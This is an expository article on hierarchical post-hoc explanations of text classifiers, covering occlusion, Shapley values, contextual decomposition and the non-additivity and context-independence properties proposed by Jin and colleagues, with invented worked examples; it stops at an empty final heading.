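# Hierarchical explanations of compositional semantics in neural sequence models: non-additivity and context-independent importance

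## Scoring words and phrases in a classifier's prediction

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Accurate classifiers are mostly neural networks, which turn words into vectors of numbers and pass those vectors through layers of non-linear arithmetic. Nobody can tell from these numbers why a given review was classified as negative. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain such predictions after training, without changing the model. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey by Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single input, from global ones, which describe a model's behaviour on most or all inputs. It also distinguishes methods that use the network's internal values from methods that only change the input and record how the output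 changes.

Hierarchical explanation is a form of post-hoc explanation that scores phrases as well as words and arranges the scores in a tree, from single words up to the whole sentence. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) proposed that these scores should have two properties. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means that a phrase gets the same score in every sentence where it appears. They argued that the leading earlier methods lack the second property and offered two replacements.

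### Class scores and phrase scores

Write a sentence of $T$ words as $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, where each $x_t$ is the word's embedding, a vector that stands in for the word inside the network. The network's last layer produces one number for each class. This number is the class score $s(x)$, also known as the logit. A function called softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities: for class $j$,

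$$p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j(x))}{\sum_k \exp(s_k(x))}.$$

Explanations of this family use $s(x)$ rather than the probability because the same change in score can change the probability by very different amounts. Suppose there are two classes and a word adds 2 to the gap between their scores. If the gap was 0 before, the probability of the leading class rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the gap was already 4, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.998, because softmax flattens out near 1.

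A phrase $p$ is a run of one or more consecutive words in $x$. Its phrase score $\phi(p, x)$, also called "importance" or "attribution", measures how much $p$ contributes to the model's score for a class. It is positive if the phrase raises the class score and negative if the phrase lowers it. With several classes, a phrase has several scores, which have to be combined into one number to colour the phrase on a page. With two classes, *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) took the difference between the two scores. For a task with many classes, Jin and colleagues took the score for the predicted class minus the highest score for any other class.

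The network does not store a value for a phrase's contribution, so each method computes $\phi$ in its own way, and researchers have no measured true value to compare it with. Much of the argument in this literature is therefore about which properties a good $\phi$ should have.

### Two models: LSTM and BERT

The experiments use two kinds of network. The older is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a sentence one word at a time from left to right. It carries two vectors along: a cell $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and a state $h_t$, which the next step and the output layer use. Both start at zero. At each word the network computes

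$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here the matrices $W$ and $V$ and the bias vectors $b$ come from training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory survives. The vector $g_t$ is candidate new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell shows in the state. After the last word the class scores are

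$$s(x) = W_l h_T,$$

with $W_l$ one more trained matrix.

Murdoch and colleagues point out that the input gate $i_t$ and the candidate content $g_t$ both depend on the current word and on everything before it, so their product mixes the influence of the current word with that of the earlier ones. For example, suppose that at the word "interesting" the candidate content for one entry of the cell is 0.8. If the input gate is 0.9, the word adds 0.72 to the memory. If an earlier "not" has lowered the gate to 0.1, the same content adds only 0.08. It is hard to say whether the difference of 0.64 should be attributed to "not" or to "interesting".

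Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the newer model, BERT, on large amounts of unlabelled text, then adapted it to particular tasks by adding a single output layer and training further ("fine-tuning"). BERT is a Transformer and has no left-to-right memory. In each layer, every position computes a weighted average of vectors from all positions in the sentence, with weights that depend on how well the positions match (the "attention" mechanism), so every word's vector soon contains information from all the others. An artificial token, [CLS], is placed before the sentence, and its final-layer vector goes into the output layer, which gives $s(x)$.

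In both models, the output layer receives the whole sentence as one vector, which is $h_T$ in the LSTM and the final [CLS] vector in BERT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found [CLS] to be a poor bottleneck, because other positions and middle layers hold useful information that it drops. A phrase score should ignore this dropped information, because the score measures what the model used for its prediction, and information that never reaches the final vector has no effect on the prediction.

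### Input occlusion

The most direct way to score a phrase is to take it out and see what happens. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this for words by setting a word's vector to zero. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Jin and colleagues use the plain difference in class score, and this is the version that counts here:

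$$\phi(p, x) = s(x) - s(x_{-p}; 0_p).$$

The second term is the class score of the same sentence with $p$ replaced by padding, a meaningless filler token normally used to bring short texts up to a common length. This method, called input occlusion, needs no access to the network's internals and takes one extra run of the model per phrase.

Take the sentence "the film is not interesting" and the score for the class "positive". The numbers are invented.

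| Input to the model | $s(x)$ |
|---|---|
| the film is not interesting | −2.0 |
| the film is not [pad] | −0.5 |
| the film is [pad] interesting | +1.8 |
| the film is [pad] [pad] | 0.0 |

Occlusion gives "not" a score of −2.0 − 1.8 = −3.8, and the phrase "not interesting" a score of −2.0 − 0.0 = −2.0. The word "interesting" gets −2.0 − (−0.5) = −1.5. This word of praise counts as evidence against the film because the sentence is less negative without it. Jin and colleagues use this case to motivate their work.

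Murdoch and colleagues found the same problem in a Yelp review containing the phrase "used to be my favorite". "Favorite" is strongly positive, with a coefficient in the 93rd percentile in a simple linear model, yet the earlier methods they tried on their LSTM, including occlusion, scored it as neutral or highly negative. In the earlier example, occlusion's −1.5 correctly measures what the word does in its sentence, but it already includes the effect of "not". Someone who wants to see how the model got from a positive word to a negative phrase needs the word's own score first.

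Li and colleagues use the same sensitivity to find words that mislead a model. In their tables, a negative score means that the model does better on the correct label when the word is erased. The most negative word for one of their LSTMs was "revelatory", in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The review is labeled negative, and its one enthusiastic word pushed the model away from that label.

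### Additive attribution

A second family of methods scores single words only. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the family its name and its definition. An additive attribution method explains a prediction by a linear formula,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

in which $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is that word's score. With all words present the scores add up, exactly or nearly, to the model's output. A phrase has no term of its own in the formula, so its score can only be the sum of its words' scores.

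The best-known scores of this kind are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. With the four invented numbers above, and the rest of the sentence held fixed, "interesting" changes the score by +1.8 if it is added first and by −1.5 if it is added after "not", so its Shapley value is +0.15. For "not", the two changes are −0.5 and −3.8, so its value is −2.15. The two values must sum to the total change from adding both words, which is −2.0. The method splits the effect of the negation between the two words, which leaves "interesting" with a value near zero.

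*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces Integrated Gradients, another scoring method. It averages the slope of the output along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies each input number's average slope by the change in that number. The user has to choose the baseline, which can be difficult. Murdoch and colleagues report that they experimented at length and corresponded with the method's creators before settling on a row of full stops. GradSHAP draws many baselines at random and averages over them, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains for a different application. Jin and colleagues use GradSHAP to represent additive methods in their comparisons.

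### Compositional semantics and a tree of scores

Compositional semantics is the study of how the meaning of a phrase arises from its parts and the way they combine. In work on sentiment classifiers, the "meaning" of a phrase is how far it moves the class score. Negation turns "bad" into the mild praise of "isn't a bad film", and intensification makes "very good" stronger than "good". In a sentence with "but", the second half can override the first. Murdoch and colleagues discuss a film review in which the critic writes that it is easy to love the actress, but that her choices get harder and harder to understand. The review is negative overall even though its first half is positive.

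*Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) illustrates a hierarchical explanation with the phrase "not very good". The shape of this tree follows the one in the paper, but the scores, again for the class "positive", are invented.

```
not very good          -1.6
├── not                -0.7
└── very good          +2.1
    ├── very           +0.2
    └── good           +1.3
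```

At the bottom of the tree, "good" is positive and "very" is close to neutral. The phrase "very good" scores 0.6 more than the sum of its two words' scores. Adding "not" lowers the total to −1.6, although the scores of "not" and "very good" add up to +1.4. The tree is meant to show these differences between a phrase's score and the sum of its parts' scores, called the surplus. An additive method would divide the −1.6 among the three words, and the score of "very good" would just be the sum of its two words' shares.

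Such a tree describes the model, not the English language, so if a classifier combines two phrases badly, a faithful tree has to show the bad combination. Singh and colleagues give an example from an LSTM that wrongly predicted that a review was positive. Their tree correctly scores "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, which says that the cast does not lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The error appears only at the node where the two phrases join, so word scores alone would not have located it. Its position suggests that the network had learned a wrong rule for combining the phrases.

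### The datasets and the order of the work

Jin and colleagues ran their experiments on three datasets. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains film reviews of 2 to 52 words. People labelled the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's parse tree (the diagram of its grammatical structure). Yelp polarity contains business reviews, with four or five stars counted as positive and one or two as negative. In TACRED, the task is to identify the relation between named entities in a sentence. For example, "chief engineer of the" followed by an organisation's name is evidence that the person belongs to its top staff.

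The phrase labels make SST-2 the most useful of the three, since they allow a comparison between a method's phrase scores and human judgement. Jin and colleagues kept these labels out of training for that purpose. On Yelp the scores describe untypical texts: the average review runs to about 160 words, but both Murdoch and colleagues and Jin and colleagues scored only texts of 40 words or fewer. The classifiers that Jin and colleagues set out to explain were these:

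| Dataset | Units in the LSTM's state | LSTM result | BERT result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 128 | 82% accuracy | 92% accuracy |
| Yelp polarity | 500 | 95% accuracy | 96% accuracy |
| TACRED | 300 | F1 of 0.64 | F1 of 0.68 |

F1 combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The LSTMs have one layer, while the BERT models have twelve, with 768 numbers per position, so a method that works layer by layer has far more chances to introduce errors in BERT.

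Murdoch and two colleagues published contextual decomposition (CD) in 2018. It works only for LSTMs and splits every hidden value into a part due to the phrase and a remainder. Later that year, two of the three researchers worked with Singh to extend CD to other kinds of network and add a clustering procedure that builds the tree. The resulting method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), appeared at ICLR 2019. Jin and colleagues introduced two more methods in a 2019 paper for ICLR 2020. Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) averages input occlusion over many sampled contexts, and Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD) applies the same averaging to CD.

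## Non-additivity, or when a phrase is not the sum of its words

Jin and colleagues write the first of their two properties as an inequality. For a phrase $p$ with words $x_i$ in a sentence $x$,

$$\phi(p, x) \neq \sum_{x_i \in p} \phi(x_i, x).$$

Additive attribution methods break this rule for every phrase.

Taken literally, though, the inequality is too strong. A one-word phrase always has the same importance as its word, and some models are additive. Suppose a linear classifier computes its class score by adding word weights, with −1.5 for "dull" and +0.1 for "film". Then "dull film" contributes −1.4, the sum of the two weights, and a method that reported any other number would be reporting an interaction the model doesn't have. A weaker reading is more sensible, in which a method must be able to depart from the sum and should do so when the model does.

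### The surplus

The size of the departure is itself informative. For a phrase that consists of two adjacent parts $p_1$ and $p_2$, the surplus is

$$\phi(p_1 p_2) - \phi(p_1) - \phi(p_2).$$

In this example, the phrase "not interesting" has no sentence around it, and $v$ is the score of the class "positive" when only the listed words are present. These invented numbers differ a little from the ones used for occlusion, which came from inside a sentence.

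| Words present | $v$ |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −0.4 |
| interesting | +2.0 |
| not interesting | −1.6 |

If each phrase's score is its $v$, the surplus is −1.6 − (−0.4) − 2.0 = −3.2. This is the effect of the negation. It comes from combining the two words and is larger in magnitude than either word's score alone.

In a tree with two branches at each node, the surpluses add up to the difference between a phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores. In the earlier tree for "not very good", joining "very" and "good" gave a surplus of +0.6. Joining "not" to "very good" gave a surplus of −1.6 − (−0.7) − 2.1 = −3.0. The three words sum to +0.8, and 0.8 + 0.6 − 3.0 = −1.6, which is the score of the whole phrase.

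Jin and colleagues take the surplus from game theory, where players can form coalitions and $v$ is what a coalition earns. *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, 2006) compares what two players earn together with the total they earn separately. If the pair earns more, the players complement each other. If it earns less, they are redundant or interfere with each other. If the amounts are equal, they do not interact. A linear classifier is an example of this last case, which is another reason not to read Jin's inequality as ruling out equality.

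Fujimoto and his co-authors also warn that comparing the pair with its members is not enough, because two players may behave differently once others have joined. They therefore define the marginal interaction of players $i$ and $j$ in the presence of a coalition $T$:

$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

When $T$ is empty, the marginal interaction is the surplus. To see how $T$ can matter, suppose that it contains the word "only" and that a model scores "only" at 0, "not only" at −0.2, "only interesting" at +1.4 and "not only interesting" at +2.2. The marginal interaction of "not" and "interesting" is then 2.2 + 0.2 − 1.4 + 0 = +1.0, compared with −3.2 without "only". Game theorists usually handle this dependence on $T$ by averaging over all the coalitions that the remaining players could form. Jin and colleagues borrow the definition of the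 surplus but average over other sentences instead.

### What Shapley values do with the surplus

In the phrase "not interesting", adding "not" first changes the score by −0.4, and adding it second changes the score by −1.6 − 2.0 = −3.6, so its Shapley value is −2.0. For "interesting", the two changes are +2.0 and −1.2, so its Shapley value is +0.4. The two values add up to −1.6, the correct score for the phrase.

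A shorter way to get the same numbers is to add half the surplus to each word's own score: −0.4 − 1.6 = −2.0, and 2.0 − 1.6 = +0.4. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) prove in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that a Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the words that take part in it, however many there are.

Once the surplus is divided in this way, nobody can recover it from the word scores. A linear classifier that gives "not" a weight of −2.0 and "interesting" a weight of +0.4 also has Shapley values of −2.0 and +0.4, but it has learned nothing about negation. It treats "not" as a strongly negative word in its own right. If "bad" alone scores −2.0 in both models, the linear classifier must give "not bad" −4.0, while a model that has learned negation might give it +0.5. A user who sees only the scores −2.0 and +0.4 cannot tell which of the two models produced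 them.

### Negation in an LSTM

Murdoch and colleagues used a surplus to look for negation in a trained LSTM, which had 168 units in its state and classified 87.2% of the SST reviews correctly. They searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words that the parse tree divides into a negation and the thing negated. The first two words of the first branch had to include a negation word, such as "not", "n't", "lacks", "never" or "nobody", and the second branch had to carry positive or negative sentiment. Because the labels are noisy, they also accepted non-neutral phrases whose second branch merely contained a non-neutral phrase.

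The researchers sorted these cases into two groups by the human label of the whole phrase. "Isn't a bad film" is a positive negation, and "isn't very interesting" is a negative one. For each phrase, they subtracted the CD scores of the negation word and the negated part from the CD score of the whole phrase, which gives −3.2 in the invented example. They plotted the results for both groups alongside the interactions of all phrases shorter than five words.

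With CD, the two groups were clearly separated and both lay at the outer edges of the overall distribution, so negation was among the strongest interactions in the network. With leave-one-out (Murdoch and colleagues' name for occlusion), the groups overlapped noticeably around zero, and many negations appeared to involve no interaction. The gradient-based baselines and an older decomposition method could not be included in the comparison because they score a phrase by adding up its words' scores, which makes every surplus zero by construction.

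This is good evidence that the LSTM had learned something about negation and that CD could extract it, but it has limits. Murdoch and colleagues report the separation as a plot of two distributions, with no error rate. The two groups also depend on human labels rather than on what the network did with each phrase. If the LSTM had processed some of the negations incorrectly, a faithful method would have put those on the wrong side, and the plot would have looked worse.

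A second check gives looser support for the same conclusion. CD produces a vector for each phrase before it produces a score, and Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors for words and for two-part interactions across the training and validation sets. The nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, which seems right, but such neighbours seem unlikely if the interactions were noise.

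### Detecting an interaction and scoring a phrase

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, object to using non-additivity as a score. Their example is a review containing "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible". Suppose that "bad" alone scores −2.0, "awful" alone −2.2, and the two together −3.0, because the second word adds little to the first. The pair's score minus the sum of the individual scores is −3.0 + 2.0 + 2.2 = +1.2. A method that reports this difference as the pair's score would label two negative words as positive.

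The sign is correct. For the class "negative", the same surplus is −1.2, which is the redundancy that Fujimoto and colleagues describe. The surplus shows whether the words affect each other and in which direction, but a reader who sees a coloured phrase wants to know which way the phrase pushes the prediction. Tsang and colleagues measure these separately. To detect interactions, they square the surplus, which removes its sign, and average the result over the original sentence and a version in which neutral tokens replace the other words. To score a phrase, they drop the two middle terms and keep only the difference between the phrase present and the phrase absent, which here gives −3.0.

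Game theorists had already distinguished a coalition's influence from the interaction among its members. In *Axiomatic characterizations of generalized values*, Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto study the overall influence of a coalition $S$, computed as a weighted average of $v(T \cup S) - v(T)$, the amount that $S$ adds when it joins another coalition $T$. If all the weight is on the case where $S$ joins nobody, its influence is $v(S)$. For example, "not interesting" with no other words around has an influence of −1.6, while the interaction between its two words is −3.2. Putting all the weight on the case where $S$ joins everyone else gives the same measure as input occlusion.

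Tsang and colleagues aimed the objection at the Shapley Taylor Interaction Index and Integrated Hessians, two methods that use a form of non-additivity as the score of a group. It does not seem to apply to the hierarchical explanations of Jin and colleagues, where each node in the tree holds the phrase's own score and the surplus appears only when someone subtracts the scores below it. The node for "bad awful" would show −3.0 above −2.0 and −2.2, so the reader could see that the phrase is negative and that the second word added little.

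The experiments Tsang and colleagues ran on a BERT sentiment model fit this answer. They compared each method's word scores with the coefficients of a linear model (word ρ) and its phrase scores with the human sentiment labels (phrase ρ), using the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores. They tested methods that were too slow for longer phrases on pairs only.

| Method | Score it gives a phrase | Word ρ | Phrase ρ |
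|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | the phrase's own score | 0.768 | 0.794 |
| SCD | the phrase's own score | 0.709 | 0.742 |
| Integrated Gradients | sum of the words | 0.568 | 0.737 |
| Shapley Taylor Interaction Index | averaged interaction | 0.754 | 0.286 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | averaged interaction | 0.168 | −0.018 |

The Shapley Taylor index does about as well as SOC on single words, but its performance drops sharply on phrases, where its score measures the interaction between words. The two methods of Jin and colleagues handle phrases without such a sharp drop.

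The Integrated Gradients row gives less support to the case for non-additivity, because a plain sum of word scores follows the human labels almost as well as SCD does. Perhaps most phrases in film reviews are close to additive, so a method can miss every negation and still correlate well. Whatever the reason, a high phrase ρ is weak evidence that a method handles composition. The negation experiment is a more direct test because it includes only phrases where a sum should fail.

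The objection still applies in one case. Murdoch and colleagues suggest reading their interaction score like the coefficient of a multi-word feature in a linear model. That works as long as the single words' coefficients are shown with it. A coefficient of +1.2 for "bad awful" shown alone would mislead in the way Tsang and colleagues describe.

### Groups of words as single units

Zheng and colleagues (ICML 2025) start from a puzzle about Shapley values, which change depending on whether the players are words, fragments of words or whole phrases. Suppose a model adds 4 to its score when all four words of "raining cats and dogs" are present, and nothing otherwise. If each word is a player, each gets 1, so "cats and dogs" gets 3 in total. If "cats and dogs" counts as one player, there are only two players, and each gets 2.

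They call this a conflict of attributions. To explain it, they break the model's output into effects of two kinds. An AND effect appears only when all the words in a set are present, as in the idiom. An OR effect appears when at least one is present. In "boring and disappointing", either word may be enough to set off the same negative response. Writing $I(T)$ for the total effect of a set of words $T$, they define the score of a group $S$ as

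$$\varphi(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{|S|}{|T|}\, I(T).$$

A group's score is summed over the sets that contain the whole group, and the group takes a share in proportion to its size. "Cats and dogs" gets three quarters of 4, or 3, which matches the sum of its three words' Shapley values. Zheng and colleagues prove that any remaining gap between a group's score and that sum comes from effects that involve some of the group's words but not all of them. Earlier researchers had tried to push the gap towards zero. Zheng and colleagues argue that the gap is a fact about the model and that explanations should show it, which is a stronger defence of non-additivity than Jin and colleagues gave.

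Their group score differs from a phrase score, however. Suppose "not interesting" has only AND effects: −0.4 for "not", +2.0 for "interesting" and −3.2 for the pair. Only the pair's effect covers the whole phrase, so $\varphi$ is −3.2, which is the surplus. The phrase's own score also includes the +1.6 that the words contribute separately, so it is −3.2 + 1.6 = −1.6, the sum of the two Shapley values. On the same assumption, "bad awful" gets +1.2, and the objection of Tsang and colleagues applies in full.

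OR effects can repair that case. The scores for "bad awful" also fit an OR effect of −1.2 for the pair, with separate effects of −0.8 for "bad" and −1.0 for "awful", which makes the group score −1.2. Zheng and colleagues choose the account with the smallest total strength, and this one totals 3.0, against 5.4 for AND effects alone. But two accounts can tie. For "not interesting", the total is 5.6 with no OR effect, and also 5.6 with an OR effect of +2.0 for the pair, an AND effect of −1.2 for the pair, −2.4 for "not" and 0 for "interesting". The group score is −3.2 on the first account and +0.8 on the second, and the four numbers available from the model are not enough to choose between them.

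The decomposition looks more useful for deciding whether a model treats a group of words as a unit at all. Zheng and colleagues take the effects that involve any word in the group and compute the share of their total strength that comes from effects involving every word in it. For "not interesting", counting only AND effects, the share is 3.2 out of 5.6, or 0.57. They first tested the measure on small networks trained to reproduce 20 formulas with known interactions. True units scored 0.948 on average, while groups that cut across the real interactions scored 0.013. In a version of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, "mesmerizing performances" scored 0.743, while "rivaling blair", which splits the film title "Blair Witch", scored 0.425. The difference is in the expected direction, but these are individual examples. The method also takes a lot of computation because it needs the model's output for every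 subset of the words. The researchers therefore picked ten words per sentence by hand, and even ten words require 1,024 inputs.

### A non-additive method can still get the surplus wrong

Non-additivity is easy to achieve, and input occlusion has it. In the invented example, removing "not" raises the score from −1.6 to +2.0, so occlusion gives "not" a score of −3.6. It gives "interesting" −1.6 + 0.4 = −1.2, and the whole phrase −1.6. The word scores sum to −4.8 rather than −1.6, so the inequality of Jin and colleagues holds.

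The surplus from these scores is −1.6 + 3.6 + 1.2 = +3.2. It has the right size and the wrong sign. This is no accident of the numbers. For any phrase with two parts, in any sentence, writing out the occlusion scores gives

$$\phi(p_1p_2) - \phi(p_1) - \phi(p_2) = -\Delta_{p_1p_2}v(T),$$

where $T$ is the rest of the sentence. The effect of the negation enters the score of "not", enters the score of "interesting" as well, and enters the score of the phrase once, so subtracting the parts from the whole removes it once too often.

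A reversed sign alone does not explain why leave-one-out did poorly in the negation experiment, because it would have swapped the two groups and left them just as far apart. Instead, the groups overlapped near zero. One possible cause is that leave-one-out, as Murdoch and colleagues describe it, measures the change in log-probability, which is small when the model is already confident about a review.

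## Context independence, or one score for a phrase in every sentence

The second property that Jin and colleagues propose concerns what happens to a phrase's score when the words around it change. A phrase score is context independent if

$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$$

for any two sentences $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that contain the phrase $p$. The word "interesting" must then get the same score in "the film is interesting", "the film is not interesting" and "an interesting failure". The weights of a linear classifier have this property automatically, because each word has one weight for all sentences. Input occlusion lacks it, because the effect of removing a word depends on the words that remain.

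Context independence is an odd requirement for an explanation of a single prediction, since the model itself reacts to "interesting" differently in different sentences. The argument for it is based on the surplus.

### The argument from the surplus

To find out whether two colleagues work better as a team, an employer has to know what each produces without the other's help. Jin and colleagues make the same point about phrases, using the notation of game theory.

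They start from the premise that the surplus should be a marginal interaction in the presence of some set $S$ of other words. The marginal interaction of two phrases can be rearranged into three differences:

$$[v(S \cup p_1p_2) - v(S)] - [v(S \cup p_1) - v(S)] - [v(S \cup p_2) - v(S)].$$

Each bracket is the amount a phrase adds when it joins $S$, so the surplus equals the marginal interaction if $\phi(p) = v(S \cup p) - v(S)$ for all three phrases. The middle bracket does not contain $p_2$, so the score of $p_1$ must not depend on $p_2$. Likewise, the score of $p_2$ must not depend on $p_1$.

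So far, each phrase's score only has to be independent of the other phrase. Jin and colleagues also make $S$ empty, so that each score is independent of every word outside its phrase.

### Why occlusion reverses the sign

Occlusion scores each part with the other present, and for "not interesting" it gave a surplus of +3.2 instead of the true −3.2.

The proof that this happens for every input with two parts is short. Let $v(\varnothing) = 0$, so that the model's score is zero when both parts are missing. The occlusion scores are then

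$$
\begin{aligned}
\phi(p_1) &= v(p_1p_2) - v(p_2), \\
\phi(p_2) &= v(p_1p_2) - v(p_1), \\
\phi(p_1p_2) &= v(p_1p_2).
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the first two from the third gives

$$v(p_1) + v(p_2) - v(p_1p_2) = -\,[\,v(p_1p_2) - v(p_1) - v(p_2)\,],$$

which is the true surplus with a minus sign in front. If $v(\varnothing)$ is not zero, it enters both surpluses in the same way and the result still holds.

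Occlusion is an extreme case of a more general problem. Suppose a method scores the whole phrase correctly but adds a fraction of the true surplus $I$ to each part's own score, so that $\phi(p_1) = v(p_1) + \lambda_1 I$ and $\phi(p_2) = v(p_2) + \lambda_2 I$. The computed surplus is then $(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,I$.

| Method | "not" | "interesting" | $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ | Computed surplus |
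|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word alone | −0.4 | +2.0 | 0 | −3.2 |
| "not" alone, "interesting" after "not" | −0.4 | −1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | −2.0 | +0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | −3.6 | −1.2 | 2 | +3.2 |

If the word scores include a small part of the interaction, the computed surplus is closer to zero but keeps its sign. For example, it is −2.56 when each word's score includes a tenth of the interaction. The surplus is zero when the two scores together include the whole interaction, and it has the wrong sign when they include more.

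### Which words a score has to ignore

The argument so far does not establish context independence. Jin and colleagues require the two phrases to be scored independently "at least between each other", and introduce the wider restriction of context independence as a further step.

An example in their appendix shows that the narrower requirement can be enough. They study "very" and "interesting" while keeping "not" in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "not" and "not very" both score −0.4, "not interesting" −1.6 and "not very interesting" −1.2. Given "not", the word "very" adds 0, "interesting" adds −1.2 and "very interesting" adds −0.8. The surplus is −0.8 − (0 − 1.2) = +0.4, because "very" softens the criticism. Without "not", "very" might score 0, "interesting" +2.0 and "very interesting" +2.6, for a surplus of +0.6, because "very" strengthens the praise. Both surpluses are marginal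 interactions with the right sign, even though the scores are not context independent, since "interesting" scores −1.2 with "not" and +2.0 without it.

The stronger requirement makes sense when the scores have to fit into a tree. Suppose the tree first joins "very" to "interesting" and then joins "not" to the result. At the upper join, the score of "very interesting" has to be independent of "not". At the lower join, the surplus is a marginal interaction only if all three scores use the same $S$, so the scores of "very" and "interesting" have to be independent of "not" as well. In a longer sentence, the same reasoning applies at every join up to the root, which has no words outside it. If each node has a single score and every surplus in the tree is a marginal interaction, $S$ must be empty throughout. Apart from the effect of its position, a phrase's score then depends only on the phrase,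 so it is the same in every sentence.

A tree that mixed the two sets of numbers, with 0 for "very", −1.2 for "interesting" and +2.6 for "very interesting", would show a surplus of +3.8, which is not the interaction in either context. So the case for full context independence is good for a tree with one score per node, but weaker for studying a single pair of phrases.

Making $S$ literally empty would mean giving the phrase to the model alone, the method called Direct Feed. Jin and colleagues define the context-independent importance of a phrase as an average instead:

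$$\phi^g(p) = \mathbb{E}_x\,[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus p) \mid p \subseteq x\,].$$

The averaged score for a phrase $p$ is the average fall in the class score when $p$ is masked, taken over sentences that contain $p$. Each phrase gets one number, so the score is context independent. But in some sentences "not" comes just before "interesting". If this happens in one in ten of the sentences containing "interesting", and nothing else interacts with the word, its average is 0.9 × 2.0 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 1.68, which is 2.0 plus a tenth of the interaction. An averaged score can therefore be context independent and still include a little of the influence that the argument was meant to exclude.

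### Words whose sentiment depends on the noun

Unpredictability is good in a film's plot but bad in a car's steering. Suppose a classifier trained on film and car reviews gives "unpredictable plot" +1.5 and "unpredictable steering" −1.8, while "plot" and "steering" alone score 0. Context independence allows only one score for "unpredictable", even though the word raises the score in one phrase and lowers it in the other.

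If half of its occurrences are about plots and half about steering, its average is −0.15 and the word looks neutral. The surplus is +1.65 with "plot" and −1.65 with "steering". If nine occurrences in ten are about plots, the average is +1.17, and the tree for the car review looks like this:

```
unpredictable steering   -1.8
├── unpredictable        +1.17
└── steering              0
```

The surplus is −2.97. A positive word and a neutral word combine into a negative phrase, as they might in a negation, but here "steering" only determines which sense of "unpredictable" applies. The tree cannot distinguish these two kinds of composition.

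The scores of the two-word phrases are still correct here, so the example does not refute context independence. But a single word's score describes only its usual effect in some collection of texts, and adding more car reviews to the collection would change the score even if the model stayed the same. Occlusion, which gives "unpredictable" −1.8, is better for finding which word made this particular car review negative.

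### A global score in a local explanation

The broader objection is that a person whose review was misclassified wants an explanation of that prediction, and a score averaged over other people's sentences may describe something that did not happen in it.

Jin and colleagues accept that their scores for words and phrases are global explanations, and arrange these scores in a tree to explain a single case. At the bottom of the tree, "interesting" has its usual score, averaged over surrounding contexts. Each phrase higher up includes more of the actual sentence. The root covers the whole sentence, which leaves no surrounding context to average over, so its score describes only that sentence.

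This is a good answer when the words that interact are close together, as "not" and "interesting" are. It is less convincing for a sentence like "the steering, which my brother had praised for weeks, was unpredictable". The tree might join "was" to "unpredictable" first and add "steering" only at the top. Every node below the top that contains "unpredictable" would then show the word's usual sentiment in film reviews, even though the model may have assigned the word its negative sense as soon as it processed it.

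On their project page, Jin and colleagues call context-independent scores a natural fit for extracting classification patterns, because a pattern found in one sentence is of little use unless it also works in others. From an LSTM trained on TACRED, SCD extracted the phrase "a sister," followed by a person's name, as evidence that two people are siblings. Patterns from the film-review models included "neither funny nor provocative" and "kill the suspense" for negative reviews. These are individual examples, with no count of how often each pattern holds in other sentences.

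A simpler way to get one score per word is to average its context-dependent scores over many sentences. Jin and colleagues did this for all 2,210 test sentences of SST-2 and compared the averages with a linear model's coefficients. For BERT, averaging raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.29 for occlusion and from 0.627 to 0.628 for SOC. SOC gained little because it already does most of this averaging when it computes each score. Averaging barely narrowed the gap between the two methods, though many words probably occur in only one or two test sentences, which leaves little to average. The comparison also favours context-free scores because the linear model's coefficients are themselves context free.

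### Over-reaction to group names

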